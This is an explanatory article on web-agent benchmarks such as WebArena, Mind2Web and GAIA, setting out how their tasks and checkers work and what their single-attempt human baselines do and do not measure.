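# Browsing and web-navigation benchmarks for AI agents: what single-attempt human baselines do and do not measure

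## What are web agent benchmarks, and what is a human baseline?

A web agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by searching, reading and acting on websites over many steps. Most web agents today pair a large language model with software that shows the model a web page, carries out the model's commands, such as clicks, in a browser, and shows it the result. A benchmark for web agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each one right or wrong. Developers run an agent on the tasks and publish the share it completed.

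Many benchmark papers compare the agent's score with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the benchmark's tasks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported that its best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, against 78.24% for people. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reported 92% for people and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. Agents have improved quickly since then, but the human figures have not changed, and *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still quotes both human figures. When an agent passes a human baseline, the conclusions a reader can draw depend on what the people did to produce it.

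### The parts of a benchmark

A task begins with an instruction in ordinary language. In WebArena, the agent might have to find out when the user last bought shampoo or post a question on a forum. Zhou and colleagues wanted instructions to state goals rather than list steps, so they asked annotators to avoid tasks that one or two actions could accomplish. The annotators wrote 241 fill-in-the-blank templates, which yielded 812 tasks.

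Benchmarks also differ in whether the website is live, a saved copy or a self-hosted copy. GAIA sends agents to the live web, which is realistic, but a correct answer can become wrong when someone edits an article or takes down a page. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses saved snapshots of pages from 137 real websites, so that every agent sees the same thing. The real sites kept changing, and nearly half of the original tasks went out of date within two years, according to earlier research that Yuan and colleagues cite. An agent using a saved copy can also visit only the pages that somebody visited during the recording.

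A self-hosted copy is a working website that runs on the researchers' own machines. WebArena has four main ones (a shop, a forum, a site for software projects and the back office of an online store), filled with data from real sites of the same kind. Researchers can reset each site to its starting state, so an agent can explore freely and even break things. Yuan and colleagues object that such sites lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, which makes agents look more robust than they are. People who take the test on these sites don't face these nuisances either, which presumably inflates the human score a little too.

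A benchmark also defines what an agent may do. WebArena's agents can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, change tabs, go to a URL and end the task with an answer. In the original experiments, they had at most 30 steps. GAIA leaves the choice of tools open, but it never requires an agent to do more on a website than click around it, so agents don't have to upload files, post comments or make bookings.

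The last part is the checker, usually a program, which decides whether the attempt succeeded. (An attempt is one try at one task by one person or agent; many papers say "trial" or "run".) Some checkers compare the agent's answer with a stored one. Others inspect the state of the website afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, explains that this matters because an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Mind2Web's checker instead compares each of the agent's actions with the action a person took at the same point. Zhou and colleagues criticise this approach because it counts a different route to the same goal as an error.

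The success rate is the share of attempts that the checker marks as correct.

### One task from instruction to score

In one WebArena task, the agent must find the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders in a store's history. The agent starts out logged in as the store's owner. It receives the current page as a text outline with a number for each button and link, and it replies with one command at a time, such as clicking the element with a given number. It might open the list of orders, filter for cancellations and count how often each name appears. It ends the task by issuing the "stop" command with its answer in brackets.

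The stored answer for this task is "Samantha Jones", and the checker requires an exact match. The name alone scores 1, and any other response scores 0, including, on a strict reading of the rule, a full sentence that contains the name. Some other tasks accept any answer that contains the required text, and others use a language model to judge whether the answer means the same thing as the stored one. The success rate is the average score across all tasks.

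The same rules apply to people, who lose points for mistakes that have little to do with browsing skill. Some of WebArena's human participants gave only a customer's name when the task asked for a name and an email address. A person who noticed the mistake a minute later would have had no second attempt to fix it.

### Three things that go by the name of human performance

A *reference trajectory* is a recorded sequence of human actions that serves as the answer key. Mind2Web has one for each task. Paid workers demonstrated tasks they had proposed themselves, and the researchers then removed unnecessary steps and discarded bad recordings. The workers would score 100% against this key because it records what they did. The key doesn't measure how often another person, given the same instruction and no preparation, would reach the goal. Mind2Web accordingly reports no human success rate.

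An *answerability check* establishes that a task has a reachable and unambiguous answer. Anthropic recommends that developers write a reference solution for every task, because one working solution proves that the task is possible and that the checker accepts a correct result. One success is enough, even if many other attempts fail. The check also doesn't require a person. In WebForge, an AI agent replays the intended solution in a browser, and 934 of 1,260 generated tasks passed.

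Only a *measured success rate* is a human baseline in the strict sense. People receive the instruction without the answer and attempt the task, and the checker scores them by the same rule as the agent. WebArena's 78.24% is a measured success rate from five computer science graduate students who worked on one task from each of 170 templates.

Some published human baselines serve both to check that the questions are answerable and to measure human performance. GAIA's 92%, for example, comes from annotators whose main job was to find out whether the questions were ambiguous. When such figures are quoted outside their original papers, a reader who sees "human 92%" and "human 78.24%" a few lines apart cannot tell that they were produced differently.

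Human baselines are fairly common in the wider field of language model benchmarks, more so than statistical analysis of the results. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of these benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 32.4% made a comparison with a human baseline, while 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Success at least once and success every time

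An agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models generate text partly at random and one bad word early on can cause the rest of the attempt to go wrong. It is therefore useful to consider the per-task success probability of an agent or person, which is the fraction of many attempts at a given task that would succeed. Two measures are based on this probability.

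- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. For example, if an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding at a task and makes three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. With a single attempt both measures equal 75%, and the gap between them grows with each additional attempt.

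Because p is unknown, researchers estimate the two measures from repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. This estimate is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups that contain at least one success. Researchers then average each estimate over the tasks.

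The older measure, pass@k, comes from code generation, where a programmer can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. A customer can't choose among several attempts at a refund, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The benchmark tests customer service agents, which talk to a simulated customer and change orders or flight reservations under a company's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. *τ-bench* made pass^k popular, and *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents that use software tools, still uses it and credits *τ-bench*.

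Both formulas assume that one attempt does not affect the next. An agent can meet this condition because a developer can restart it with an empty memory. A person remembers details such as where a button was, even after the website is reset, so pass^k needs more careful handling for people than for agents.

### Validity, reliability and precision

Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity, an idea from psychological testing, as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. A benchmark can therefore be more valid for one claim than for another. The same WebArena score might be good evidence of skill at back-office work for an online store but poor evidence of skill at researching a medical question.

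Reliability, for an agent or a person, means dependable performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task give the same outcome. Robustness is steady performance when conditions change, for example when a tool fails or the user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is how little harm its failures do.

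Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success at a task, estimated from repeated attempts. They then average the result over tasks. The score is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.25 when it has a 75% chance of success. Counting constant failure as consistent is useful because a user soon learns not to give the agent that task. They point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails at certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

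Precision is a property of the measurement. A score is precise if it would change little when the whole exercise was repeated with fresh attempts, or with other people and tasks of the same sort. Specialists in educational and psychological testing often call this "reliability" too, which is confusing because the word also describes how consistently an agent or person performs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task is very inconsistent, but a thousand attempts would measure its success rate to within about three percentage points. A very dependable person who tries only ten tasks would still get an imprecise score.

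### One human attempt per task

Benchmark builders now often run agents several times, but they have rarely had people repeat tasks. *TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of repeated human attempts at questions that call for a web search. Its table comparing the dataset with earlier resources lists six well-known benchmarks as having a single trial per task: Mind2Web, WebArena, GAIA, WebVoyager (tasks on 15 live websites), WebWalkerQA (questions that test how models move through websites) and BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find but easy to verify).

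Zhang and colleagues drew up the table to show that AI developers lack records of how people learn from failed attempts, and one label is enough for that purpose. But the label applies to quite different practices, which matters to anyone interpreting a human baseline. Mind2Web's single trial is a cleaned-up demonstration of success. WebArena's is a real test, but it covers only 170 of the 812 tasks, and the rest have no human score. GAIA had two new annotators answer each question independently of its writer, so a question can have several human answers, but nobody measured a second attempt by the same person.

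Whether the lack of repeated attempts matters depends on the claim. An average over single attempts is the right kind of evidence for the claim that graduate students like WebArena's complete about 78% of such tasks when they first see them. Recruiting more people and using more tasks would improve that estimate more than having the same five students repeat the old tasks.

The same average cannot support the claim that people are more consistent than agents. With only one attempt per task, a figure of 78% could come from people who always succeed at 78% of the tasks and always fail at the rest, or from people who have a 78% chance of succeeding at every task. The average also doesn't show how well people would do with a second attempt, which may be much better. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, many participants who got a question wrong at first went on to answer it correctly. Repeated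 attempts alone would not show that an agent browses the web better than people do, because the tasks would also have to resemble the browsing that people actually do.

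## How do Mind2Web and WebArena work, and what did people do in them?

Mind2Web and WebArena both appeared in 2023, and researchers still build on their tasks. Only WebArena has a human success rate, because the people in Mind2Web recorded its answer key.

### How workers recorded Mind2Web's answer key

Deng and colleagues chose 137 websites popular in the United States, covering travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and took only workers with at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%. Applicants also had to complete a questionnaire and a series of test demonstrations. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that these workers may be better at using the web than most people.

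Each worker picked a website, read ten sample tasks generated by ChatGPT, and proposed up to five new ones. The researchers asked for realistic goals that take several interactions to reach, and ruled out step-by-step directions. They then chose which proposals to accept. Workers earned 5 cents for a batch of proposals and 80 cents for each accepted task they demonstrated, so nearly all their pay depended on producing a usable recording.

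Before recording a demonstration, workers explored the website, practised the task, closed pop-ups and cleared CAPTCHAs. They then went back to the homepage, reset any changed values and began recording. At each step, they clicked an element of the page, such as a button or text field. The recording software blocked the click, prompted them to choose an operation, and performed it. For actions that would affect other people, such as booking an appointment, workers could choose a fake click, which the software recorded but did not send to the website. At the end, they could rewrite the task description.

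The researchers reviewed 2,411 demonstrations and discarded 61. Among the remaining 2,350, they adjusted 390 task descriptions to match the recorded actions and removed unnecessary steps from 187 recordings. The finished recordings average 7.3 actions.

The researchers kept 2,350 of 2,411 recordings, but this 97% is not a human success rate. A worker who got lost three times in practice before finding the way left the same record as one who found it at once. When a recording didn't match its instruction, the researchers could change the instruction. These are sensible ways to produce a clean answer key, but they remove most of the information about how hard people found the tasks.

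### How Mind2Web scores an agent

At each step, the agent receives the task, a saved copy of the current page and the previous actions. It must predict the next action, which consists of an element and an operation (click, type text or select a menu option). Deng and colleagues calculate four scores.

- *Element accuracy* is the share of steps at which the agent picks the worker's element or an equivalent one.
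- *Operation F1* measures how closely the words of the agent's operation match the words of the worker's operation.
- *Step success rate* is the share of steps at which both the element and the operation are correct.
- *Task success rate* is the share of tasks in which every step is correct.

Deng and colleagues average the first three metrics over the steps within each task and then over tasks, so long and short tasks count equally.

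F1 combines the share of the agent's words that match the recording (P) with the share of the recorded words that the agent produced (R), using the formula 2PR / (P + R). If the worker typed "New York" and the agent types "New York City", then P is 3/4 and R is 1, counting "type" as a word, so F1 is about 0.86. The step still fails because the operation is not fully correct. A click involves no text, so its score is either 1 or 0.

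Deng and colleagues give "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?" as an example of a high-level goal. Suppose the worker typed the city, clicked the search button and opened a tab labelled "Tomorrow". An agent that types the city but then clicks "New York, NY" in the suggestions under the text field can fail, even though that click would lead to the same forecast.

| Step | Worker's action | Agent's action | Element correct? | Operation F1 | Step correct? |
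|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "New York" in the location field | Same | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Click the search button | Click "New York, NY" in the suggestions | No | 1 | No |
| 3 | Click the "Tomorrow" tab | Same | Yes | 1 | Yes |

The agent gets 2/3 for element accuracy, 1 for operation F1, 2/3 for step success and 0 for task success, even though the user would have got the forecast on the real website.

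Deng and colleagues allow for some equivalent actions. A button often contains a separate text label, and clicking either has the same effect, so their software accepts the nearest clickable element around the recorded one and any visible part inside that clickable element. The software doesn't accept a different series of steps that reaches the same goal.

The test also helps agents in one respect. After the mismatch at step 2, the agent chooses its next action from the worker's page and action history, not from wherever its own action would have led. An agent that makes a real mistake is therefore put back on course, which wouldn't happen on a live website. This means step success can overstate how well an agent would do on its own, even though task success can understate it.

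In the original experiments, the best version of the researchers' own agent, running on Google's Flan-T5 language model, got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from websites it had trained on, but only 5.2% of whole tasks. Long tasks are harder to get right because every step must match. An agent that matched 95% of steps would match only about 70% of seven-step tasks in full (0.95⁷), if its misses were independent.

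The same rule would have made a human baseline meaningless. If a second group of workers had attempted the tasks without seeing the recordings, their score would have measured how often two people happen to take the same route.

### From saved pages to live websites

Deng and colleagues acknowledged that their test can fail an agent for taking a workable route. Xue, Qi and colleagues made the same criticism in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). They also found that 47% of a random sample of 650 Mind2Web tasks were either impossible to carry out or had an outdated recording.

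How much the scoring understates agents is harder to estimate. The highest task success rate in the original Mind2Web paper was 7.1%. When Xue and colleagues had people judge agents on live websites, SeeAct, a fairly simple agent from early 2024, completed 30.7% of tasks, and OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%. Scoring accounts for only part of the difference, and how much is unknown, because the underlying models had also improved and some of the tasks were different.

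*WebCanvas* (2024), an earlier attempt to move Mind2Web to the live web, re-examined 780 of the tasks, dropped 96 that had expired and 142 that were ambiguous or hard to mark, and kept 542 as Mind2Web-Live. Its checker still relies on part of a reference answer, the "key nodes" that a successful attempt has to pass through, such as a particular page address. The tasks have 2,439 key nodes for 4,550 recorded steps, so an agent has some freedom about what it does in between. Xue and colleagues point out that a redesign of the website can move or remove a key node.

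Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They took 167 tasks from Mind2Web unchanged, rewrote 24 more, borrowed 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 themselves. They left out websites with strong protection against bots and promised that if a task stopped working, they would replace it with a new one of similar difficulty. In their experiments, they started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google Search.

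That last condition came from a check on another benchmark, WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Half the tasks in a benchmark that appears to test navigation can therefore be solved by this kind of search.

In Online-Mind2Web, at least two people review the agent's actions and screenshots to judge whether it completed the task, rather than comparing its actions with a stored recording. Another person settles disagreements. Because human review is slow, Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which uses a language model to list the task's requirements, pick out the relevant screenshots and decide whether the agent met the requirements. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human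 verdict about 86% of the time.

Online-Mind2Web also records how many steps a human annotator needed for each task. Xue and colleagues call a task easy if it took at most 5 steps, medium if it took 6 to 10, and hard if it took 11 or more. They also use the count to measure efficiency, and found that Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the annotator on the tasks it completed. This comparison measures the length of successful attempts, not how often a person would fail. A human success rate would make sense on this benchmark, since the judges accept any route, but the main results do not include one.

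### How WebArena's websites, tasks and checks work

Zhou and colleagues chose which kinds of website to build for WebArena by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picking the four most prominent categories. This is a reasonable way to find realistic tasks, although computer scientists probably spend more time than most people on sites for software projects.

WebArena's shop lists about 90,000 products, its forum holds 127,390 posts, and its software site has 300 projects. Zhou and colleagues added a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a notepad, user manuals and an offline copy of English Wikipedia. They also gave the user a history of more than 35 orders placed over two years, which an agent can look through when asked about earlier purchases. Resetting a site takes between a few seconds and a minute.

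The 241 templates yield a little over three tasks each on average. One template asks for an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and the task writer fills in the site names. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" means copying one software project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" means copying many. GPT-4 completed every task for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined.

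There are three kinds of task. In information-seeking tasks, the agent must give an answer in words. In navigation tasks, it must reach a certain page, such as the list of code changes waiting for the user's review. In the remaining tasks, it must change something, for instance by deleting a review or editing a profile.

For information-seeking tasks, two people worked out the reference answer, and a third settled any disagreement. The checker compares the agent's answer with this reference using one of the text comparisons described earlier. A language model makes some of these comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues tested it against their own judgment on 40 answers, it agreed with them on 39.

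For the other tasks, a short program inspects the websites. One task is to post a question on a forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York City. The program finds the user's latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" (the forum's New York section) and its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can get there by any route, which removes the main weakness of Mind2Web. But because the program only looks for a few words, it would accept a post that read "I sold a car in NYC" and reject a valid question about "a car in New York".

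Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a user asks for the shop's phone number, which the shop doesn't publish, so the correct response is "N/A". These tasks test whether an agent says it can't find the information or makes up an answer.

### WebArena's human study

The five graduate students did one task from each of 170 templates, so the other 71 templates have no human result. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. The students received largely the same guidelines as the agents, including the advice to stop if a task seemed impossible. They took 110 seconds per task on average.

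Zhou and colleagues published percentages without counts, but the counts can be calculated. The overall success rate of 78.24% is 133 out of 170 tasks. The percentages for information-seeking tasks and for all other tasks are possible only if the 170 tasks split into 79 and 91, and the successes in the two groups add up to 133. A separate breakdown into possible and impossible tasks gives the same total.

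| Tasks | Published success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.24% | 133 of 170 |
| Information-seeking | 74.68% | 59 of 79 |
| All others | 81.32% | 74 of 91 |
| Possible | 77.30% | 126 of 163 |
| Impossible | 100% | 7 of 7 |

These counts are strong evidence that each task had a single human attempt. If all five students had tried all 170 tasks, there would have been 850 results, and the published percentages could have been the same only if the number of successes in both main groups happened to be a multiple of five. With one attempt per task, the human baseline took about five hours of work in total, or about an hour per student if they split the tasks equally. A sample of 170 attempts has a margin of error of several percentage points on either side.

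The students did worse at finding information than at changing things on a website. This may be because people can often see whether filling in a form worked, but can't easily tell when an answer they wrote is incomplete.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed the recordings of the 37 failures. In half of them, the student had misread the request (giving a distance instead of a travel time, for example), left out part of the answer or filled in only part of a form. The other half were more serious failures. If the students had avoided the smaller mistakes, which affected about 18 tasks, they would have scored about 89%. The published figure therefore reflects care as well as ability. Five students working through dozens of artificial errands with nothing at stake may have been less careful than someone handling their own orders.

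The participants also knew more than most people about the subject matter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add code to a project) or how to create a product in the back office of an online store, and they expected that people with other backgrounds might score differently. A group without technical training would probably have scored lower on the software tasks, at least on a first attempt.

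### Comparing the students with agents

The original WebArena paper reported that students completed 78.24% of tasks and GPT-4 completed 14.41%, but the two had slightly different instructions. The students were told that some tasks might be impossible, while GPT-4 got its 14.41% without that advice. With the advice, it scored 11.70%, because it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Using the higher score favoured the agent slightly but didn't change the conclusion in 2023, since the gap was more than 60 points either way.

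The choice of tasks matters more now that the gap has closed. Agents usually attempt all 812 tasks, while the students attempted 170. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, a paper on an agent from the Japanese company NEC, recalculated the scores of three earlier agents on the tasks from the human study. All three did better there than on the full benchmark:

| Agent | All tasks | Tasks from the human study |
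|---|---|---|
| SteP | 33.5% | 40.8% |
| CUGA | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | 74.9% |

The students' tasks were thus 2.6 to 7.3 points easier for agents than average. If they were easier for people too, the students would have scored below 78% on the full benchmark. Comparing an agent's score on all 812 tasks with the human figure therefore probably puts the agent at a slight disadvantage.

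Sources disagree on the number of these tasks. The original paper gives 170, but Oyamada and colleagues count 179 and refer to the recordings that WebArena's developers released. The published score cannot come from 179 tasks, because 140 successes would give 78.21% and 141 would give 78.77%. Perhaps the released recordings include a few tasks that did not count towards the score. The discrepancy is minor, but even a careful comparison "on the same tasks" may not use exactly the same ones.

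### What the checks get wrong

All of these figures depend on the checker, and WebArena's checker makes quite a few mistakes. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 1,302 agent attempts for a benchmark called AgentRewardBench, and they warn that fixed rules may fail to recognise success. In their WebArena data, which Xue and colleagues reproduce, human judges accepted 55.1% of the attempts by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7, while the official rules accepted 30.8%. For an agent running on GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%. The average difference across four agents was 12.2 points.

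The rules also made errors in the other direction. Human judges rejected about a fifth of the WebArena attempts that the rules accepted. The difference between human and automatic verdicts was 24 points for Claude 3.7 but only 4 for an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.3, so the choice of checker affects how far apart two agents appear to be.

The problem persists with newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena and had people review every attempt that the checker marked as failed. In each of four experiments with different prompts and step limits, the reviewers found between 9 and 14 attempts that had succeeded, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Typically, the agent had given a correct answer in an unexpected format or made a change to a website that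 the checker missed. Because the reviewers looked only at failures, their corrections could only raise the score, and some of the attempts that passed may also have been wrong.

### WebArena Verified

Researchers at the software company ServiceNow and their collaborators reviewed every WebArena task, rewrote ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that did not fit their task. The resulting benchmark, *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), keeps the original websites and all 812 tasks.

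The largest change is to the marking. The old checks often looked for a string of characters inside the answer. The new ones first convert dates, prices and other common types of data to a standard form. ServiceNow's documentation for the public release, *WebArena-Verified*, gives the example of a task that asks for monthly order counts, where "Jan", "January" and "january" all count as the same month. The software no longer needs a language model to decide whether two answers agree. For tasks that change something, it examines the traffic between the browser and the website to see what the agent did.

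Agents must also answer in a fixed format. They state whether they retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page, and they report either success or a specific reason for failure. This makes the test stricter in some cases. In the documentation's example, an agent is asked to retrieve data but only opens the page that contains it. The original check passed the agent because it had reached the right page, but the new check fails it.

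El hattami and colleagues report the effect of the repairs for only one agent, whose false negatives (successful attempts marked as failures) fell by about 11%. That is a useful improvement, but an agent that phrases its answers differently could gain more or less.

The team also selected a smaller set of difficult tasks to make testing cheaper. The paper's abstract describes 137 tasks and an 83% cut in the cost of evaluation. The version that ServiceNow later released has 258 tasks, according to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*. The team ranked tasks by how eight agents had performed on them, and then limited how many could come from each category. The tasks were therefore chosen for being hard for agents. People may find some of them easy and others difficult, so the students' 78.24% doesn't show how well people would do on this subset.

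### The human score under the repaired checks

Nobody appears to have published a new human score since the repairs. The abstract of *WebArena Verified*, the documentation, and the release notes (ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, 2026) don't include one. In May 2026, Oyamada and colleagues still used the human score from 2023.

Better checks raised GPT-5.5's score, but they might not raise the human score much. The original review attributed all 37 of the students' failures to the students themselves. If that review was right, the checker rejected few correct human answers. If the students had instead lost as many points to the checker as GPT-5.5 did, their true success rate would be between 84% and 87%. Clearer instructions could still raise the human score, since some students misread the request.

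Other repairs could lower the score. Zhou and colleagues reported why students failed, but reported no similar review of the 133 successes. Some of those may have passed only because the old checks were lenient, as with the agent that opened the right page and stopped there. Overall, the repairs could raise or lower the students' score, and I would not estimate by how much from agents' results, because agents' answers differ from people's in style and in the mistakes they contain.

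An agent's score on WebArena Verified can't be compared directly with the students' 78.24% until someone repeats the human study, because the instructions, the checks and the required answer format have all changed. The set of tasks can also differ. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on only 789 of the 812 tasks because its authors could not download the Wikipedia data needed for the other 23.

Correcting only the agent's results creates a similar problem. Oyamada and colleagues found so many errors in the original checker that three people verified every verdict on their agent by hand. The agent scored 80.4%, which they compared with the human score of 78.2%, but nobody had corrected the human score in the same way. The difference is about four of 179 tasks, so changing a handful of verdicts on the students' attempts could widen the agent's lead or reverse it.

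Rescoring the students' old recordings would solve only part of this, because the students worked from the old instructions and never gave their answers in the new format. A new study would be more convincing and not difficult to run. ServiceNow's documentation includes a small program that opens a browser, lets a person attempt a task, has them enter what they did, and scores the result with the repaired checks. At the students' pace, 170 tasks would again take about five hours.

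## How do GAIA and BrowseComp work, and what did people do in them?

GAIA and BrowseComp ask an agent to find a fact and report it in a few words. The agent doesn't have to change anything on a website, so the checker only compares its answer with the reference answer. People scored 92% on GAIA and about 25% on BrowseComp. This gap has more to do with how the questions were selected than with the people who answered them. GAIA's developers kept questions that people answered correctly, while BrowseComp's developers kept questions that people couldn't answer quickly.

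### GAIA's questions

By 2023, language models were passing exams in law and medicine, and many benchmark developers responded by looking for even harder subjects. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues instead wanted questions that are simple in concept but tedious to work through. They argued that artificial general intelligence depends on a system being as robust as the average person on such questions. Their case depends heavily on the human score, because GPT-4's failures would mean much less if people had failed too.

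GAIA has 466 questions, some of which come with a file such as a spreadsheet or an image. Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels, mainly by how many steps and tools each question's writer needed to answer it.

| Level | Questions | Rough guide | Human score | Average time for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | At most one tool and five steps | 94% | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 | 245 | About five to ten steps, several tools | 92% | 10.5 minutes |
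| 3 | 75 | Any number of steps and tools | 87% | 17.7 minutes |

Each GAIA question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. The checker ignores some differences in format but otherwise requires an exact match. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions and kept the answers to the other 300 secret for a public leaderboard.

One Level 1 question asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients and *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, that ran from January to May 2018. It specifies the website of the US National Institutes of Health as the source. The writer found the site through Google, searched it for "h pylori acne", switched to the clinical trials section, opened the matching result and checked the dates. The writer then opened the table view and scrolled down to the enrolment figure, which was 90. This took eight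 steps and eight minutes. (Eight steps is more than the guide for Level 1 allows, so the levels are approximate.)

None of these steps requires medical knowledge, but pasting the question into a search engine doesn't bring up the answer. When Mialon and colleagues tried this with GAIA's questions, the first page of results was enough to answer 7.4% of those at Level 1 and none at the higher levels.

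### How annotators validated GAIA

Most of the work went into making sure that each question had only one correct answer. Ambiguity is hard for a writer to notice. For example, the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article may depend on which version a person reads.

Mialon and colleagues had two new annotators independently answer each of 623 draft questions. They counted a question as valid if both annotators gave the question writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. By this definition, 68% of the drafts were valid overall, with 75% valid at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. When annotators disagreed and nobody had made a mistake, the researchers repaired the question if they could and removed it otherwise.

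The annotators came from Surge AI, a data-labeling company. All lived in the United States, and the published breakdown of their education lists only bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. Mialon and colleagues call them non-experts, which is fair for a question about a clinical trial, but they were better educated than the average person the researchers refer to in their argument about general intelligence.

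### What the 92% measures

The researchers calculated the human score from the same answers they used to validate the questions. The score is the share of those answers that were correct, counting only valid questions. No separate group of people took the finished test.

Under this definition, every valid question had at least one correct answer from the two new annotators, so the score could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% implies that both annotators were right on about 84% of the valid questions and only one was right on about 16%. At Level 3, only one was right on about a quarter of the valid questions.

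Whenever the annotators disagreed, someone had to decide whether the person had made a mistake or the question was flawed. A person's mistake lowered the human score, but a flawed question was excluded from the score along with the wrong answer to it.

The annotators also seem to have judged their own answers. In the one completed validation form that Mialon and colleagues published, the annotator's entry reads "my answer matches the correct answer", and another field is for the cause of any mismatch. A program checks an agent's answer and can reject a correct one because of its format.

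Zhang and colleagues' description, "a single trial per task", is only roughly right for GAIA, because two people attempted each question once. Comparing the two answers gives some idea of how often two people disagree, but not of how often one person would answer the same question correctly on different days.

### How filtering raises a score

To see why it matters that the same answers served both purposes, suppose two people attempt each of 25 clear questions, and every person has a 60% chance of answering any of them correctly. On average, both will be right on 9 questions, only one on 12, and neither on 4. The score then depends on which questions the researchers keep.

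| Questions kept | Number | Correct answers | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 25 | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| All except those that both people got wrong | 21 | 30 of 42 | 71% |
| The same, minus half of the split questions | 15 | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Only those that both people got right | 9 | 18 of 18 | 100% |

The people are equally good and the questions equally hard in every row. Two new people would be expected to score 60% on the 9 questions in the last row. The first two scored 100% because the filter kept the questions they happened to get right and threw out the rest.

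Real questions also differ in difficulty, and the filter tends to remove the hard ones. Even new people would therefore do better on the remaining questions than on the original set.

Luck probably had little effect on GAIA's score. If everyone has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and the researchers drop only the questions that both people get wrong, the score on the rest is p / (1 − (1 − p)²), or 1 / (2 − p). A score of 92% then corresponds to a true p of about 91%. The difference is small because two people who are nearly always right rarely both fail.

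The 199 or so drafts that failed validation matter more. If they were all badly written, removing them was correct and the 92% needs no adjustment. But if they were all clear and just difficult, people's success rate on the full set of drafts was between 63% and 79%. The lower figure counts only correct answers to the valid questions, which made up 68% of the drafts and had a 92% success rate. The failed drafts can add at most 16 percentage points, because no more than one of the two annotators matched the writer's answer on any of them.

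The first case is probably closer to the truth, since Mialon and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to subtle ambiguity. But more than half of the Level 3 drafts failed, and a long question gives both the writer and the annotators more chances to make a mistake. The human score is therefore more likely to be too high on Level 3 than on the other levels.

### Errors that remained in GAIA

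Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguities may remain in GAIA. On Hugging Face, the website that hosts the dataset, several users have reported reference answers they believe are wrong. *OWL* (2025), a paper on a system of several agents working together, attributed 9.62% of the system's failures on GAIA to ambiguous language or questions. The percentages in its breakdown fit a total of 52 failures, so 9.62% would be five questions.

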